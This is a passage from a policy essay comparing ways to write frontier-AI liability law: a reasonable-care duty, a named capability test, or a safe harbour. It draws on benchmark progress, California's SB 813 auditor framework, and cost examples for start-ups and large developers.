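| Firm dependent on AI | Chooses its own methods, but a strict ruling could stop its main product | Knows when it may release a model, but one bad rule affects most of its revenue | Gains a clear route to release, but the route may change every year |
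| Start-up | Avoids fixed testing costs, but may need expensive legal advice | Can ignore the safeguard if its model scores low | Gets a ready-made checklist, but larger rivals may have written it |
| Affected party | Has protection against unforeseen dangers if someone enforces the duty | Can check compliance if scores are public, but has no protection from dangers the test misses | Can see the minimum safeguards, but may lose a claim if they prove inadequate |
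| Who fills the gaps | The developer first, then a court | Whoever designs and runs the test | The authors of the technical standard and the agency that approves it |
| How it could fail | Courts may act only after a disaster | Developers may game the test, or it may age | A weak technical standard may become the most that anyone does |

Courts would have some guidance in applying the reasonable-care draft. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that judges could use documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to decide what careful developers do. The agency suggests, among other things, having a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risk. On this argument, a developer without such a plan could be liable for harm that the plan would have prevented. But these documents don't contain a clear template for governing frontier development, so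 judges would still have to decide much of what reasonable care requires.

Legislators need a good reason to write a particular technical test into law. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) would allow this only if three conditions are met: a law that doesn't mention the technology would be impractical; the danger is severe, plausible and caused by the technology itself; and the benefits exceed the harms. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen might qualify, but a general intelligence test probably wouldn't, because a high score might come from harmless abilities.

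The cost of a technical standard may matter most to start-ups. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05 percent of that revenue, while one with $50 million spends 20 percent. A start-up could skip the approved standard and follow only the general duty of reasonable care, but a court might treat that choice as evidence of carelessness.

### How quickly a named test ages

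Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, can become outdated within a year. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, in March 2025, leading models scored below 5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 50 percent in December, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6 percent in February 2026.

That took eleven months. SB 813, a California bill on AI auditing, took more than sixteen months to go from its first committee vote to the governor's signature. If legislators had written a limit of 50 percent on this test into a bill in April 2025, no leading model would have reached it then, but some would have exceeded it well before the bill became law.

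Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was slower but still fast compared with the pace of legislation. Anthropic reported a score of 49 percent for its best model in October 2024, 62.3 percent in February 2025 and 80.9 percent in November 2025. The February model scored 70.3 percent when Anthropic let it make several attempts and select the best. The same model would have been above or below a legal limit of 65 percent, depending on how the developer ran the test.

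Neither benchmark measures danger directly, so their histories don't prove that a test for biological or cyber threats would become outdated as quickly. But such tests often depend on the same general skills, including programming and reasoning.

When a test in the named-test draft becomes outdated, every new model exceeds the limit, so every developer must use the listed safeguard. A model scoring 95 percent needs only the same safeguard as one scoring 51 percent, even if it is far more dangerous. Start-ups that the limit was meant to spare may also have to pay for a safeguard their models don't need.

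Developers can also game the test by giving a capable model weak instructions and no tools, so that it scores 49 percent. A score can become outdated after release, too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what systems can do, without a fixed threshold for training computation, and notes that the boundary changes with a system's tools and permissions.

A safety margin would help account for improvements made after a model is tested. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of improvement from better tools and instructions, after which the developer must write a new safety case. If officials think a score of 50 percent is dangerous and expect a model to gain 15 points from new tools in a year, they could set the limit at 35. The rule would then cover some harmless models, and it would still miss some dangerous ones if the gain were 30 points.

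### How a safe harbour can hand the drafting to industry

The safe-harbour draft moves the technical detail out of the statute and into a standard, which an agency can update without a new law. But most of the engineers who understand frontier models well enough to write that standard work for the companies that must follow it.

California's legislators considered several ways of dividing this work in SB 813. The May 2025 version, described in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have given developers certified by a private body a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume a developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. According to the Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the attorney general could have chosen industry consortia as certifiers for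 three-year terms. A group of developers might then have written the requirements, certified its own members and improved their position in court.

Under the bill as it stood in January 2026, a new state commission would have chosen the certifiers, but each certifier would still have set its own requirements, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Fathom, the bill's sponsor, argued that expert bodies could adapt faster than fixed rules. TechNet, an industry association, replied that the bill lacked clear incentives and would create uncertainty. The state's Chamber of Commerce and an association of lawyers who represent consumers also opposed the bill. Certification alone evidently didn't win over the industry groups, though they may have objected to its likely cost or strictness.

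A later version, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required the commission to write both minimum standards and more advanced ones. The more modest final law, whose chaptered text is on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to designate expert auditors and publish the criteria for choosing them, but doesn't require any developer to buy an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

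Industry still has a guaranteed place, because the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law lists consumer, labour and civil society groups among those the agency consults "as appropriate", but doesn't guarantee them a place. Including engineers from rival companies may stop one developer from writing requirements that suit only itself, but it does less to prevent requirements that suit all the companies.

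How much this matters depends on the strength of the safe harbour. Suppose an extra safeguard costs a developer $20 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by half a percentage point. It prevents $50 million of harm on average. If q is the chance that a court would make the developer pay after a disaster, and the developer could pay in full, the safeguard saves it on average:

0.005 × $10 billion × q = $50 million × q

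| What following the technical standard does in court | Chance the developer must pay | Average saving from the extra safeguard | Worth buying for the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the case | 0% | $0 | No |
| Creates a strong presumption of care | 20% | $10 million | No |
| Counts as evidence of care | 60% | $30 million | Yes |

The percentages are invented, but the break-even point of 40 percent follows from the costs. A developer protected by a very strong safe harbour has little financial reason to do more than the technical standard requires, even when it knows an extra precaution is worthwhile. A weaker safe harbour preserves the financial reason to take extra precautions but gives the developer less certainty.

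Drafters can also limit what the safe harbour covers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting participating developers from tort claims over users' misuse of their models, but not from claims under other statutes. It suggests that legislators could limit this protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. A developer would then remain fully liable for the billion-dollar disasters that New York's first text was meant to prevent.

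*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how a company could instead receive lower penalties if it found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. This rewards a developer for looking for its own mistakes, while a safe harbour that covers only full compliance may discourage it from looking.

### Review dates, audits and public reasons

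Supporters of a safe harbour can reply that good procedures will keep the technical standard up to date and limit industry's influence. Yearly reviews would help, but models can improve a lot between them. An agency that reviewed an ARC-AGI-2 threshold each March would have found leading models scoring far below 50 percent in 2025 and far above it in 2026. The law could also require an immediate review when any model reaches a stated score or a serious incident occurs.

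The law should also specify what happens if the agency misses the review date. Otherwise an outdated technical standard could stay in force for decades, as many of the 1971 workplace limits have. If an AI safe harbour lapsed whenever a review was missed, developers would return to the ordinary duty of reasonable care, so they would have a strong reason to press for the review. For a few months, they could keep their protection for models they had already released, so that the agency's delay didn't immediately expose them to liability.

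Independent audits can show whether a developer follows the technical standard. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan defended California's new laws by arguing that industry shouldn't "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 lets developers pay designated auditors but forbids payment that depends on the result. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that a companion law, AB 1405, bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work and requires them to describe the audit's limitations.

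Nine days after signing the two laws, Governor Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for designated auditors by May 2027, about eight months before the statutory deadline. According to Mondaq, he also asked for recommendations on placing auditors inside frontier developers and having them check safety frameworks. That would resemble the close supervision Schuett and colleagues recommended. But a developer can pass every audit and still be dangerous if auditors can check only whether it complies with a weak technical standard.

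Requiring the agency to publish its reasons for each change would address that weakness more directly. SB 813 requires the agency to publish its criteria and report the working groups' findings to the legislature, but not to explain each change. Suppose a technical standard requires safeguards to block 99 percent of dangerous requests, and the agency lowers this to 95 percent. The number allowed through rises from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100. If the agency had to publish who asked for the change, what evidence they gave and how it would affect the risk, outsiders could at least challenge a fivefold increase that might otherwise look like a small adjustment. The agency could still withhold details that would help attackers.

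A drafter could also combine the three drafts. Reasonable care would remain the general duty, so that the law covered dangers nobody had listed. A developer whose model scored high on a named test would have to submit a safety case and wait for approval, rather than being allowed to release the model with a fixed safeguard. Following the technical standard would count as evidence of care but would not end a lawsuit. The law could then state exactly how much insurance each developer must carry and how victims claim on it, since compensation is where precision matters most to risk-averse people.

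This combination would give an AI-dependent developer less certainty than a full safe harbour, and a start-up whose model scored highly would have to pay for a safety case. It would also need a regulator with enough skilled staff to review safety cases promptly. If legislators don't expect to fund such a regulator, a few precise duties that outsiders can check may protect people better than a more flexible law that nobody enforces.
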